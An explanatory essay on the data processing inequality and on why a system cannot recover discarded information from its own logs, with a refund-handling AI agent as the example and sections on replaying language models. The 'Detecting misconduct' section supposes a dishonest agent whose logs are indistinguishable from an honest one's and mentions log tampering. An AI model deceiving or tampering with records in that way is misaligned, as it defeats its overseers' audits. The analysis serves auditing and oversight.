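# The data processing inequality and why a system cannot recover discarded information from its own logs

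## What does it mean for a log to hold information about what happened?

The data processing inequality states that processing a record cannot increase the information it holds about the events behind it. It is a theorem of information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how much can be learned about one thing from another. The theorem applies to anyone or anything that works from a record, including a computer program that reads its own log to find out what it did an hour ago.

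A log is the record that a system or its operator keeps of what the system did. Nearly all logs are partial, because storage costs money and whoever designs the log has to guess which details somebody will want later. Eventually somebody wants a detail that nobody kept, and reading the log more carefully cannot recover information that the log does not contain.

Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, point out that everyone has to learn about the past from traces in the present, and they ask how the natural processes in between limit what anyone can learn. Their subject is evolution, where the "log" is the present state of a lineage and nobody designed it. Someone who understands those processes and looks for the right traces can sometimes recover the past, as an optimistic view they describe holds, but there is a simple kind of case in which no one can.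 Most of what follows builds on that case.

### Two pasts, one log

If two different pasts produce the same log, no reader can tell from the log which one happened. A reader is anything that draws conclusions from the log, such as a person, a program, or the system that wrote it. Because the log is the same in both cases, the reader gives the same answer in both. If the two pasts differ on the question being asked, that answer is wrong for at least one of them. A reader that tosses coins may give different answers to the same log, but the probability of each answer is the same for both pasts.

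This is true however intelligent the reader is, though any reader could still guess correctly what happened by luck.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What is Evidence?*, makes the same point with a machine that beeps when someone enters winning lottery numbers. The machine is no help if it also beeps for losing numbers. More generally, he says an event is evidence about something only if the event happens differently when that thing is different. Light bouncing off a shoe is evidence about the shoelaces because tied and untied laces send different light to the eye. If the light lands on a rock, the rock ends up in much the same state either way, whereas photographic film does not. Similarly, a log can hold information about some questions and little or none about others.

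In many real cases, a log entry favours one past over another without proving it. For example, one past might lead to the entry nine times in ten and the other only once in ten. The log is useless for telling the two apart only if both produce every possible entry equally often. The strict version is still convenient because it needs no probabilities, so it works even when nobody knows how common each past is.

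### A refund agent with eight reasons

Suppose an AI agent (a program that takes actions by itself) handles refund requests for an online shop. It acts for one of eight equally likely reasons. Four lead it to approve the refund and four lead it to refuse. The log records only the outcome, as a single word.

| The agent's reason | About the item itself? | Outcome (all that the log keeps) |
|---|---|---|
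| Item arrived damaged | yes | approved |
| Shop sent the wrong item | yes | approved |
| Shop charged the card twice | no | approved |
| Parcel arrived late | no | approved |
| Item was on final sale | yes | refused |
| Customer had used the item | yes | refused |
| Request came after the deadline | no | refused |
| Agent suspected fraud | no | refused |

Suppose a customer asks why the agent turned down a request, and the log contains only the word "refused". Four different reasons would have produced exactly that log, so studying it can't reveal which one applied. The log does rule out the four reasons for approval, which raises the chance that the best guess is right from one in eight to one in four.

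In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded information theory, Shannon (1948) showed how to measure information. He set aside what messages mean and treated each message as one of a set of possible messages, because the equipment has to work for any of them. Likewise, the word "refused" in a log carries information only because the log could have contained "approved" instead. If an agent refused everyone, its log would contain the same word every time, and nobody would learn anything about a particular case by reading it.

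The unit is the bit, a word that Shannon credits to J. W. Tukey. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The entropy of a fact is the uncertainty about it, in bits. If the fact X can take various values x, each with probability p(x), then

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over all the values. For the refund agent each p(x) is 1/8, the logarithm of 8 to base 2 is 3, and the eight terms add up to 3 bits. Three is also the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to pin down the reason. Was it a reason to approve? Was it about the item itself? Those two answers leave a pair of candidates, and one more question settles it. The essay *Entropy, and Short Codes* does the same count for a system with eight states by giving each state a code of three binary digits and asking for the digits one at a time.

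Equal odds are the worst case. For a given number of possibilities, Shannon showed, entropy is largest when all of them are equally likely, and it falls to zero only when one of them is certain. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, a standard textbook, work through a case in between, with four possibilities whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Four equally likely possibilities would take two questions. Here, asking about the likeliest one first brings the average down to 1.75 questions, and the entropy is also 1.75 bits. (The match isn't always exact. The best achievable average lies somewhere between the entropy and the entropy plus one.)

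Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains after seeing something else, averaged over the things one might see. Writing L for the log,

H(X|L) = Σ p(l) H(X|L = l).

Half the time the log contains "approved", which leaves four equally likely reasons, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The other half of the time it contains "refused", which also leaves 2 bits, so the average is 2 bits.

Mutual information is the difference between the two, the number of bits of uncertainty that the log removes on average:

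I(X;L) = H(X) − H(X|L) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

In terms of questions, the log answers the first of the three and leaves the other two open.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(L) − H(L|X). The outcome has 1 bit of uncertainty beforehand, and knowing the reason removes all of it, so the result is again 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A log can therefore never supply more bits than its own entropy. For example, a log with room for only one of two words is not enough to answer three questions, whichever words its designer chooses.

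The amount of information a log holds also depends on the question. Suppose the customer wants to know only whether the reason for the decision had to do with the item itself. Half of the reasons to approve do, and so do half of the reasons to refuse, so the odds are even both before and after reading the log. The log therefore holds 0 bits of information on that question. Cover and Thomas prove that mutual information is zero exactly when two things are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other.

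A log entry can leave the reader less sure whether the agent suspected fraud. Before reading the entry, the chance that the agent did is one in eight, so the entropy is about 0.54 bits. The word "approved" rules out suspicion, but "refused" raises the chance to one in four and the entropy to about 0.81 bits. Averaged over both outcomes, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.41 bits, which is still below 0.54. Cover and Thomas note that in a court case, a specific piece of new evidence may increase uncertainty, although evidence decreases it on average. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty across many decisions, so it doesn't guarantee that a given entry will leave the reader surer.

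### From the event to a later explanation

So far there has been a fact and a log. Explanations come later, and to talk about them one needs two more letters. X remains the fact in question, here the agent's reason. S is the system's full state at the time, which includes everything the agent had in memory when it decided: the customer's message, the shop's rules, its own reasoning. L is the log that the system made from S. R is any later reconstruction that someone makes from L, for instance a paragraph telling the customer why the agent refused. In order of time they form a line:

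X → S → L → R

The line is a Markov chain if each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. In symbols, the probability of the whole sequence splits into a product of steps:

p(x, s, l, r) = p(x) p(s|x) p(l|s) p(r|l).

The last factor contains l but neither x nor s, so the reconstruction can depend on the original event only through what the log recorded. Equivalently, as Cover and Thomas state for a chain of three variables, the outer two are independent given the middle one. The explanation therefore gives someone who already has the log no further information about the reason.

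That is all "made from the log alone" requires, and it can be tested without algebra. Suppose the agent refused because it suspected fraud. If it had instead refused because the item was on final sale, but the log were the same, would each possible explanation have been just as likely? If so, the chain holds.

The reader can use any general knowledge that doesn't vary with what happened in this particular case, such as the shop's rules, figures on refunds in previous years, or the agent's design documents. It can also do any amount of computation. The requirement excludes only routes from what happened to the explanation that bypass the log. If the agent still has the original conversation in memory when it writes the explanation, or if it looks up the customer's email, the explanation depends on more than the log and the chain no longer holds. Evidence that arrives by such a route is called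 side information.

The amount of detail in an explanation does not show how much information it holds about what happened. Suppose a program reads "refused", picks one of the four reasons for refusal at random and writes it up in fluent prose. The explanation gives one specific reason without mentioning that the other three were possible, and it is right one time in four. The mutual information between the reason given and the agent's real reason is 1 bit, all of which comes from the distinction between "approved" and "refused".

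Information can also be lost before anyone writes a log. Suppose we want to know whether the parcel arrived damaged, and the agent had only the customer's message to go on. Then even a perfect copy of S holds no more information about the parcel than that message did.

### Good guesses without evidence

In the eight-reason example, reading the log doubles the chance of a correct guess. But when some reasons are much more common than others, a log can provide information about the reason without making a correct guess more likely.

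Suppose a shop grants 90% of its refunds for damage in transit and the remaining 10% for three other reasons, in equal shares. Someone who has never opened the log can guess "damage" every time and be right in 90% of cases. Reading the log doesn't improve the guess, because it records all of these refunds with the same word, "approved". The uncertainty about the reason is about 0.63 bits both before and after reading, so the log provides no information about why a refund was granted.

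The 90% comes from knowledge about refunds in general, so the answer is the same in the one case in ten where it is wrong. A customer or an auditor may well be asking because the case looks unusual. Similarly, a variant of Yudkowsky's lottery machine that labels every ticket a loser would be right almost every time, but nobody could use it to choose a ticket.

A log may also hold information that never changes the best guess. Suppose the same shop starts logging whether the customer attached a photo, and half of them do. The reason is damage 99% of the time when there is a photo and 81% of the time when there isn't. "Damage" is still the best guess in both groups, and overall accuracy stays at 90%. Yet the new entry provides about 0.08 bits of information on whether the reason was damage, which a reader can use to separate the nearly certain answers from those that someone ought to check.

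The accuracy of an account of the past therefore means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guesses made without the log. In the shop where damage explains 90% of refunds, always guessing damage is right 90% of the time, so an account with that accuracy may contain nothing learned from the log. An account that is right 25% of the time is twice as accurate as a blind guess in the shop with eight equally likely reasons, where such a guess is right 12.5% of the time.

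## What does the data processing inequality say, and how large is the loss?

For the line X → S → L → R, from the fact to a later reconstruction, the data processing inequality states that

I(X;R) ≤ I(X;L) ≤ I(X;S).

The log holds no more information about the fact than the system's state did, and a later reconstruction holds no more than the log. Cover and Thomas state that if any three quantities form a Markov chain X → Y → Z, then I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;Z). The theorem holds whether the processing follows fixed rules or involves chance.

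For a chain of four variables, the textbook *Information Theory* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2023) adds the limit I(X;R) ≤ I(S;L), which doesn't depend on the question. The refund agent's log has an entropy of 1 bit, so an explanation written from the log alone can hold at most 1 bit of information about anything in the agent's state, whether the question concerns the reason for the decision, the customer's tone or the rule the agent looked up first.

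Shannon defined mutual information in 1948, and the engineer Robert Fano later named it. Verdú (2024), in *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference*, recounts how statisticians took up the idea. Shortly after Shannon's paper, Kullback and Leibler introduced relative entropy, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and used it to study when a summary of data keeps everything that matters. Csiszár later extended their result to a much wider family of measures, none of which processing can increase. A measure of information would be hard to make sense of if reformatting a file could increase it, and Polyanskiy and Wu write that the inequality "underpins the whole concept of information".

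### What the log leaves out

For the proof, imagine someone who sees both the state and the log. How much they learn about X in total doesn't depend on which of the two they open first, so there are two ways to add it up:

I(X;S,L) = I(X;S) + I(X;L|S)

I(X;S,L) = I(X;L) + I(X;S|L)

This is the chain rule for information. The last term, the conditional mutual information I(X;S|L), equals H(X|L) − H(X|S,L), the average number of bits about X that the state would add for someone who already has the log. The chain rule just adds up successive reductions in uncertainty. In the first line, uncertainty falls from H(X) to H(X|S) when the person reads the state, then to H(X|S,L) when they read the log.

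Because the log came from the state alone, it adds nothing for someone who has the full state, and I(X;L|S) is zero. Setting the two lines equal then gives

I(X;S) − I(X;L) = I(X;S|L).

The right-hand side can't be negative, since seeing more never raises uncertainty on average, and that proves the theorem.

The equation is more useful than the inequality because it gives the exact size of the loss. The refund agent's state contains the reason, so it holds all 3 bits, while the log holds only 1. A person who had read "refused" would gain the missing 2 bits by looking into the agent's memory at the moment of the decision. An operator can estimate the loss by saving the full state for a sample of cases, before it is discarded, and checking how much information it adds to the log.

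The same argument applies to the step from L to R, and the losses add up:

I(X;S) − I(X;R) = I(X;S|L) + I(X;L|R).

If the shop sends every customer the same letter, explaining that it has considered the request under its refund policy, the remaining bit is lost too, for a total loss of 3 bits. The earlier program that picks a reason for refusal at random gives wrong explanations three times out of four, but its second loss is zero. Anyone who knows how the program works can infer from the invented reason that the log contained "refused".

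### When a short log is enough

The log loses no information about X when I(X;S|L) = 0. X and S are then independent given L, so the state adds nothing about X once the log is known, and the variables also form a Markov chain in the order X → L → S. A log with this property is sufficient for the question.

Cover and Thomas illustrate sufficiency with a coin of unknown bias. Suppose somebody tosses it four times and logs only the number of heads. If p is the probability of heads, each sequence with two heads has probability p²(1−p)². There are six such sequences, so once we know that there were two heads, each has probability 1/6, whatever the value of p. Learning the order of the tosses would therefore not help anyone estimate the bias, and the same is true for every other count.

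The saving can be large. A full record of a thousand tosses takes 1,000 bits, while a number between 0 and 1,000 fits in 10 bits.

Polyanskiy and Wu explain intuitively that the count is enough because someone who has it can make up data that are as good as the original for estimating the bias. If there were two heads in four tosses, they write down two heads and two tails in random order. The invented sequence has the same probabilities as the real one, whatever the bias, but it matches the real sequence only one time in six. A reconstruction can therefore be good evidence about how a system tends to behave and still be mostly guesswork about what it did on a given occasion.

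Whether a log is sufficient depends on the question. If the coin is known to be fair, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the first of the four tosses came up heads, and knowing the number of heads removes only about 0.22 bits of it. If all four tosses were heads, the first must have been heads, but if two were, the first is equally likely to have been heads or tails.

The loss also depends on which possibilities are open. In Cover and Thomas's definition, a summary is sufficient only if it loses nothing for every possible distribution of the unknown. Suppose a shop refuses only requests that arrive after the deadline. Anyone who reads "refused" in the log then knows the reason. If the shop later also refuses requests for suspected fraud, a reader can no longer tell the reason from the same entry, even though the logging code hasn't changed.

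Sufficient logs may also contain more than is necessary. Separate counts of heads for the odd and even tosses are sufficient for the bias, because anyone can add them to get the total. Cover and Thomas call a sufficient summary minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient summary, as the total can. A minimal log is the smallest one that keeps all the information about the chosen question, but it omits every detail that is relevant only to other questions.

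### A proof by imitation

Another proof needs no logarithms. Suppose one person has the system's full state and a second has only the log. The first can run the logging procedure on the state and do whatever the second would do with the resulting log. If logging involves chance, the first can draw random numbers with the same odds. In every situation, the first then gives each answer as often as the second does, so their error rates are equal. The first may also have better strategies that use the rest of the state. The lowest error rate achievable from the state is therefore never higher than the lowest achievable from the log.

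Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply this argument to AI agents. They compare a language model that has a question's full context with a team of model instances that pass each other messages derived from that context. Whoever has the context can use any method of answering from the messages, by drawing a message with the same probabilities and continuing as the team would.

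In Tran and Kiela's experiments, single models and teams answered questions that require several linked facts, with the same budget of reasoning tokens (the pieces of words that a model writes while it thinks). Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the single model was right 39.0% of the time with 500 tokens, and a team whose members worked in sequence was right 37.6% of the time. With only 100 tokens, the team did better, at 36.4% against 29.0%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares the best possible uses of the context and of the messages, because a model limited to 100 tokens is far from the best possible use. Tran and Kiela point out that the guarantee covers the full context, not just the part a model manages to use. A shorter text can be easier to use for readers with limited computing power, even though it never contains more information than the original.

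The imitation argument works for any way of scoring answers, so the state is at least as good as the log for every purpose. This holds whether all mistakes are equally bad or wrongly accusing a customer of fraud is ten times worse than missing a real case.

In the early 1950s the mathematician David Blackwell proved the converse. If one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every decision anyone might face, however serious each kind of mistake would be, then some fixed procedure, possibly a random one, turns the first into the second without any further look at the facts. This is the main result in the field statisticians call the comparison of experiments, where an "experiment" is any source of evidence about an unknown.

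Blackwell's condition is much stricter than having more bits. Suppose the refund agent could keep either of two logs. Log A records whether the agent approved the refund and whether the reason concerned the item itself, which gives 2 bits about the reason. Log B records only whether the agent suspected fraud, which gives 0.54 bits. A is better for naming the reason, but B is better for following up every suspicion of fraud, because suspected fraud and a missed deadline look the same in A. No procedure turns A into B or B into A, so neither is better for every purpose. A log with more bits is guaranteed to be at least as good for every purpose only if the other log could be produced from it.

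The two proofs also give the same criterion for when nothing is lost. Verdú shows that, under certain technical conditions, several definitions of sufficiency are equivalent, including Blackwell's, which concerns imitation, and the one that requires equality in the data processing inequality. The conditions hold whenever there are finitely many possible facts and records, so the choice of definition rarely matters in practice.

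### From bits to wrong answers

Fano's inequality converts bits into an error rate, which is more useful for anyone who wants to know how often an explanation will be wrong. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality* (2019) describes it as information theory's oldest tool for proving that something is impossible, and arguably still the most versatile and widespread.

Let a reader guess X from the log, let Pₑ be the probability that the guess is wrong, and let m be the number of values that X can take. Then

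h(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(m − 1) ≥ H(X|L),

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no fact whose probability is p.

To see why, suppose somebody who knows the truth corrects the reader. First they say whether the guess was right, which takes at most h(Pₑ) bits. If it was wrong, which happens with probability Pₑ, they also say which of the other m − 1 values is the true one, which takes at most log₂(m − 1) bits. This removes all the reader's uncertainty, so the corrections must amount to at least H(X|L), the uncertainty that remained after reading the log. If the reader is rarely wrong, the corrections are short, so the log can't have left much uncertainty.

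The refund log leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about which of eight reasons applies. A rougher version of Fano's inequality, which Cover and Thomas also give, replaces h(Pₑ) with its maximum of 1 and log₂(m − 1) with log₂ m. The error rate is then at least (2 − 1)/3, or 33%. The full version gives a minimum of about 37%.

Both figures are correct but far too low. The formula allows the true reason to be any of the seven others, although the log has already ruled out four of the eight. If a reader who has seen "refused" applies the inequality to the four remaining reasons, the uncertainty is still 2 bits, but now m = 4. With four values, the left-hand side reaches its maximum of 2 only when Pₑ is exactly 75%, which is the true error rate of the best guess.

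Fano's inequality sometimes gives the exact minimum error rate. According to Cover and Thomas, it does so when someone guesses without evidence and all values other than the most likely one are equally probable. The shop that grants 90% of its refunds for damage, and the rest for three other reasons in equal shares, meets these conditions. Its log of approvals leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty about which of the four reasons applied. The inequality then implies that anyone guessing the reason from the log will be wrong at least 10% of the time, and always guessing "damage" gives exactly that error rate.

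However, the number of bits alone doesn't determine the error rate. Suppose an AI agent acted on one of 1,048,576 equally likely messages, so identifying the message takes 20 bits. One log records the message's number in a random quarter of cases and nothing in the others. Another always records which of 32 equally large categories the message belonged to. Each log provides 5 bits on average. An investigator identifies the right message about 25% of the time with the first log, but only once in 32,768 attempts with the second, because each category contains 32,768 messages.

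Polyanskiy and Wu give a form of the inequality for cases like this, with m equally likely values:

Pₑ ≥ 1 − (I(X;L) + 1)/log₂ m.

Here Fano's inequality gives a minimum error of 1 − 6/20, or 70%. The true error for the log of numbers is close to that, at 75%, but for the log of categories error is nearly certain. The inequality limits how well the best 5-bit log could do, and a particular log may do much worse.

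### Detecting misconduct

An auditor may want to know whether a system has been behaving properly, rather than to reconstruct a particular event. Often nobody knows how common misconduct is, so there is no probability to assign to X, and mutual information isn't defined without one.

The inequality has a version for this situation. Let Q be the probabilities of the system's various states when it behaves properly, and P their probabilities when it misbehaves. The relative entropy between them is

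D(P‖Q) = Σ p(s) log₂(p(s)/q(s)).

It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same, and grows as they become easier to tell apart. If the same procedure turns states into logs in both cases, then

D(P_L‖Q_L) ≤ D(P_S‖Q_S),

where the subscripts indicate whether the probabilities are those of logs or of states. Raginsky (2016), in *Strong Data Processing Inequalities and Φ-Sobolev Inequalities for Discrete Channels*, states it in this form. The proof again adds up one total in two ways. The divergence between the two sets of probabilities for state and log together equals the divergence for the states, because the logging step is the same under both. It also equals the divergence for the logs plus whatever divergence remains between the states once the log is known. The remainder is the loss, and it can't be negative.

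The inequality still holds for a misbehaving system that might tamper with its own log, as long as S includes the system's inclination to tamper, which is part of its state. A single logging procedure then covers both cases, even though tampering seems to change the procedure.

Suppose an honest refund agent acts for each of the eight reasons equally often. A dishonest one also approves half of all requests, but treats every request it refuses as suspected fraud. If P is the dishonest agent's distribution over states and Q is the honest agent's, the relative entropy D(P‖Q) is 1 bit per decision. The relative entropy between their logs is zero, because both logs contain "approved" and "refused" in equal proportions. An auditor therefore cannot learn from the log whether the agent is honest, even after reading ten thousand entries.

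We can express this as error rates using the total variation between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. The auditor can err by accusing an honest agent or by clearing a dishonest one, and Polyanskiy and Wu show that the lowest possible sum of the two error rates is exactly 1 minus the total variation. An honest agent suspects fraud in 12.5% of cases and the dishonest one in 50%, so for an auditor who can see the agent's state in a single decision, the total variation is 37.5% and the error rates add up to at least 62.5%. The auditor reaches that minimum by accusing the agent if it suspected fraud in that decision, which accuses 12.5% of honest agents and clears 50% of dishonest ones. For an auditor with only the log, the total variation is zero and the error rates add up to at least 100%, which the auditor could also achieve by tossing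 a coin.

If the log differs even slightly between the two cases, the small differences accumulate over many decisions. If the dishonest agent refused 55% of requests instead of 50%, the auditor's two error rates would add up to at least 95% after one decision. After a thousand decisions, the auditor could get the sum down to about 11% just by counting refusals. Polyanskiy and Wu note that for any two different fixed distributions, the sum shrinks towards zero exponentially fast as the number of independent observations grows. An auditor can therefore make up for having little information per decision by reading more of the log, provided the information isn't zero.

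These limits apply however the auditor weighs the two mistakes. Raginsky considers someone who must choose an action without knowing which of two hypotheses is true, and who loses something for each wrong choice. Evidence lowers the smallest average loss this person can achieve, and Raginsky shows that the size of the reduction is a divergence that no processing can increase.

### Copies of copies

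The inequality guarantees that processing never adds information, but it does not determine how quickly information is lost over successive copies. Suppose a yes-or-no fact has even odds, and each copy of the record is made from the previous one, with a 10% chance of flipping the answer. The second copy has an 82% chance of being right, because there is an 81% chance that neither step flips the answer and a 1% chance that both do, which restores it.

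| Number of copies in a row | Chance that the last one is right | Information about the fact, in bits | Share kept from the copy before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 | 53% |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 | 60% |
| 3 | 76% | 0.20 | 62% |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 | 63% |
| 10 | 55% | 0.008 | 64% |

(For the first copy, the last column compares it with the original, which holds 1 bit.)

The share kept at each step rises towards 64% but never exceeds it. This is an example of a strong data processing inequality. For a step that turns a record L₁ into a noisier record L₂,

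I(X;L₂) ≤ η I(X;L₁),

where the contraction factor η is less than 1 and depends only on the step. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, credit the main example to Ahlswede and Gács. For a step that flips a yes-or-no entry with probability δ, the factor is (1 − 2δ)². With δ = 10% that is 0.8², or 0.64. The limit applies to any fact X that the entry depends on, so the reader doesn't need to know what the entry was originally about.

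Information declines faster than accuracy. After k copies, the chance of being right exceeds 50% by 0.8ᵏ/2, so this lead shrinks by a fifth with each copy. For small leads, the number of bits is proportional to the square of the lead, so it shrinks by a little over a third with each copy. After ten copies, a reader is still right 55% of the time, but the record has lost more than 99% of its information.

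Accuracy depends on whether each copy is made from the original or from the previous copy. If someone makes three copies from the original, each with a 10% error rate, the majority answer is right 97% of the time. If they make each copy from the previous one, with the same error rate, the third copy is right 76% of the time.

Some steps have a contraction factor of 1. In the 2015 paper, Polyanskiy and Wu describe a simple upper limit on the factor, which they trace to Dobrushin. The limit is the largest total variation between the output distributions of any two inputs, and it applies to both mutual information and relative entropy. For the 10% flip, the limit is 0.8, somewhat above the true factor of 0.64. If two inputs never lead to the same output, the limit is 1, so it doesn't show that any information is lost.

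The refund log is an example. A damaged item always leads to "approved" and a final sale always leads to "refused", so the log preserves the difference between them. Logging removes 2 of the 3 bits, but the remaining bit lasts forever if every later copy reproduces the word faithfully. Leaving out a detail loses its information once, whereas random errors remove a further share at every step. An AI agent that repeatedly summarises its own history can lose information in both ways.

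Redundancy can stop the decline. In the 1950s John von Neumann wanted to know how a computer with unreliable parts could carry out a long calculation without its errors piling up. Polyanskiy and Wu, in their textbook, describe his answer: if the parts are reliable enough, a machine can compute any yes-or-no function of its inputs with components that each take the majority of three signals. They also give a limit due to Evans and Schulman. If each component has at most K inputs and flips its output with probability δ, and a signal has to pass through at least d components to reach the final output, then that output holds at most

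(K(1 − 2δ)²)ᵈ bits

about that signal. With one input per component and an error rate of 10%, this is the chain of copies again, and the limit after ten steps is 0.64¹⁰, or about 0.012 bits. With three inputs the expression in brackets is 3 × 0.64 = 1.92, so the limit no longer forces any decline.

The same method works for records. Suppose an archive keeps a very large number of copies of a yes-or-no entry. It makes each new copy by taking the majority of three old ones picked at random, and the result still has a 10% chance of being flipped. If 10% of the copies are wrong at the start, the proportion rises to about 15% and stays there, instead of drifting towards 50%. But the archive has to start with many copies, each made separately from the original. If they all descend from a single wrong copy, voting will preserve the error.

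## When can a system learn more than its log contains?

The data processing inequality limits only what a system can learn from the log alone. A system that kept no record of why it acted can still learn the reason if it gets evidence from another source or can rerun the original computation. It can also guess the reason from what usually happens in similar cases. The guess may look as detailed as the real reason, but it adds no evidence about this particular case.

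### A second record

Suppose the refund agent emails the customer to ask about the item whenever it is considering a reason that concerns the item, and at no other time. The log contains only the word "refused", which leaves four possible reasons. If the customer still has such an email, the agent can't have refused because of a missed deadline or suspected fraud. Two reasons remain, so the best guess is right one time in two instead of one in four. If the agent sent no email, the two remaining reasons are a missed deadline and suspected fraud.

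The chain rule for information covers this case. If W is the second record, then

I(X;L,W) = I(X;L) + I(X;W|L).

The last term is the information W adds beyond what the log provides. Here the email adds 1 bit to the log's 1 bit, so together they provide 2 of the 3 bits about the reason. The theorem still applies to the pair, so an explanation written from both records can hold at most I(X;L,W) bits about the reason. If the emails pointed to the wrong pair of reasons one time in ten, they would add 0.53 bits, and the best guess would be right 45% of the time.

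A second record is useful only for what it adds to the first. A nightly copy of the refund log holds 1 bit about the reason by itself, but it adds nothing to the original. Two records can also be informative only in combination. Suppose the log gives the reason as a code from 1 to 8, and the shop reassigns the codes at random every morning. Without that day's codebook, the entry "5" holds no information about the reason. The codebook alone holds none either, since the shop drew it up before the agent decided anything. Together they identify the reason exactly, which is 3 bits, so someone who judged each record separately might throw away both.

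A backup of the system's full state at the moment of the decision would recover all I(X;S|L) bits that the log left out. An earlier backup is less useful because it lacks whatever arrived later, but it may still contain the customer's message.

Other parties' records can even hold information that the system never had. If the agent had only the customer's word that a parcel arrived damaged, a photo the courier took on the doorstep might show whether that was true. The photo shows the parcel itself, so I(X;L,W) can be larger than I(X;S), and the agent can then know more about the parcel than it did when it decided. Investigators of a 2026 incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, also used a second record.

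A system can sometimes learn more than its log contains by observing the world again. If the agent refused a request because the customer had used the item, and the item is back in the warehouse, the wear may still be visible, though the scratches could also date from the return journey. Similarly, an agent that reopens a file to find out what it read yesterday sees today's version, which may have changed. The same test applies as before. A new observation is evidence about the past if it would probably have been different had the past been different and the log the same.

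### Running the computation again

A log doesn't have to store anything that someone can work out from the rest of it. A program is deterministic if the same inputs always take it through the same states. If the log L contains a deterministic program and all its inputs, only one state S is compatible with the log, so H(S|L) = 0. The log is then enough to answer any question that someone could answer from the full state.

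A small log can be enough to recover a much larger output. If a program turns a 32-bit number into a billion digits by a fixed rule, a system that still has the program can regenerate the digits from a log containing only that number. The digits may fill a gigabyte, but their entropy is at most 32 bits because there are only 2³² possible results. Rerunning the program therefore adds no information beyond the starting number.

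Programmers use record and replay to find bugs. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a tool developed at Mozilla. Processors are mostly deterministic, so rr records only what reaches a program from outside. This is mainly the data that the operating system returns to the program, such as the contents of a file, and the exact moments at which the system interrupted the program. During replay, rr runs the program's instructions again and supplies the recorded data instead of opening files. This reproduces the program's memory exactly, with a few exceptions. A programmer can stop the replay at any point, or step backwards, and inspect a value that nobody logged.

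O'Callahan and colleagues measured how much rr has to store. A JavaScript benchmark that ran for 33 seconds used up to 419 MB of memory when rr wasn't recording it. The compressed recording grew by 0.08 MB per second, or less than 3 MB for the whole run, not counting copies of the program files. From that recording, rr can regenerate every state the program's memory went through. By contrast, a program that copied a folder of files used half a megabyte of memory, but its recording grew by 19 MB per second, plus 586 MB per second of duplicated file contents. The size of the log depends on how much data came in from outside the program, and hardly at all on how much the program computed.

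Some developers keep both an ordinary log and a replayable recording. *OmniLink* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether the logs of concurrent programs are consistent with the programs' specifications. When the tool finds a problem in a log, the developers replay the recording, made with rr, up to the instruction where the suspicious operation began. They can then examine information that the log does not contain.

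Replay fails if anything that influenced the program is missing from the recording. O'Callahan and colleagues could not make the replay tool rr work on ARM processors, where a common memory operation sometimes fails because of a hardware interrupt that the program can't observe. One unrecorded failure can make the replay diverge from the original run. The tool also restores very little of the operating system's memory, so investigators can't use a replay to examine it. Its developers assume that the program isn't trying to sabotage the recording, which an investigator of misconduct may not be able to assume.

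### Recomputing what a language model computed

Language models are unusually easy to replay. At each step, a model computes many intermediate values, called activations, from all the tokens so far and uses them to score every possible next token. The software then picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and starts the next step. Servers cache some activations to save time, but anyone with the model can recompute them from the tokens.

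The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the complete token sequence therefore determine the activations, up to rounding errors. This is true despite the random choices, because the stored tokens record their outcomes.

Suppose a model has 32 layers, and each layer produces 4,096 numbers of 16 bits for every token. Storing these numbers takes about 2.1 million bits per token. Storing the token itself takes 17 bits if the vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so the text is more than 100,000 times smaller than the activations it determines.

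*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to check whether companies that serve a model to customers run the model they advertise. The checker feeds the stored prompt and answer into a trusted copy of the model as a single input and obtains the activations at every position. This is often three to five times faster than generating the answer, because the model can process many tokens in parallel.

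If the refund agent is a language model, an operator with its weights and full transcript can recompute its internal state at the moment it refused, even though nobody saved that state. The operator would still have to find the reason for the refusal in that state, and the model's own explanation may or may not be based on it.

Replay also cannot show that the model wrote the transcript. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, someone could write a text by hand, run the model on it and record the activations. A checker who repeats the calculation will find that the activations match the text perfectly, even though the model never wrote it.

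They get around this by also recording the seed, the number that determines all the random choices. When the provider and the checker use the same seed, more than 98% of the provider's tokens match the ones the checker's copy would have picked. Where they differ, typically only two or three alternatives are plausible. Text from another source would usually fail this test. In their experiments, 300 tokens were enough to tell almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly used a compressed version of the model with 4-bit weights.

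### Missing tokens and missing weights

Suppose the agent wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before it refused, and the operator kept only a summary. Running the model on the summary may produce activations quite different from those that led to the refusal. The same problem arises if the transcript omits hidden instructions or the results of a database search.

An operator who still has all the inputs, the settings and the random seed can regenerate the lost reasoning word for word if the software is deterministic. Without the seed, the operator could run the model on the request many times and keep only the attempts that end in the recorded answer. The operator would then learn how the model tends to reach that answer, but not which reasoning it followed in the logged run.

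If a developer deletes an old model's weights, nobody can replay its transcripts, however complete they are. Running a newer model on the same text shows what the newer model computes. Exact replay requires more than the weights. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as deterministic if, under a fixed configuration, requests with the same prompt and the same starting point for the random choices always produce bit-for-bit identical scores. The configuration includes the weights, the number formats and every part of the hardware and software that affects the values.

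### Why the same prompt gives different answers

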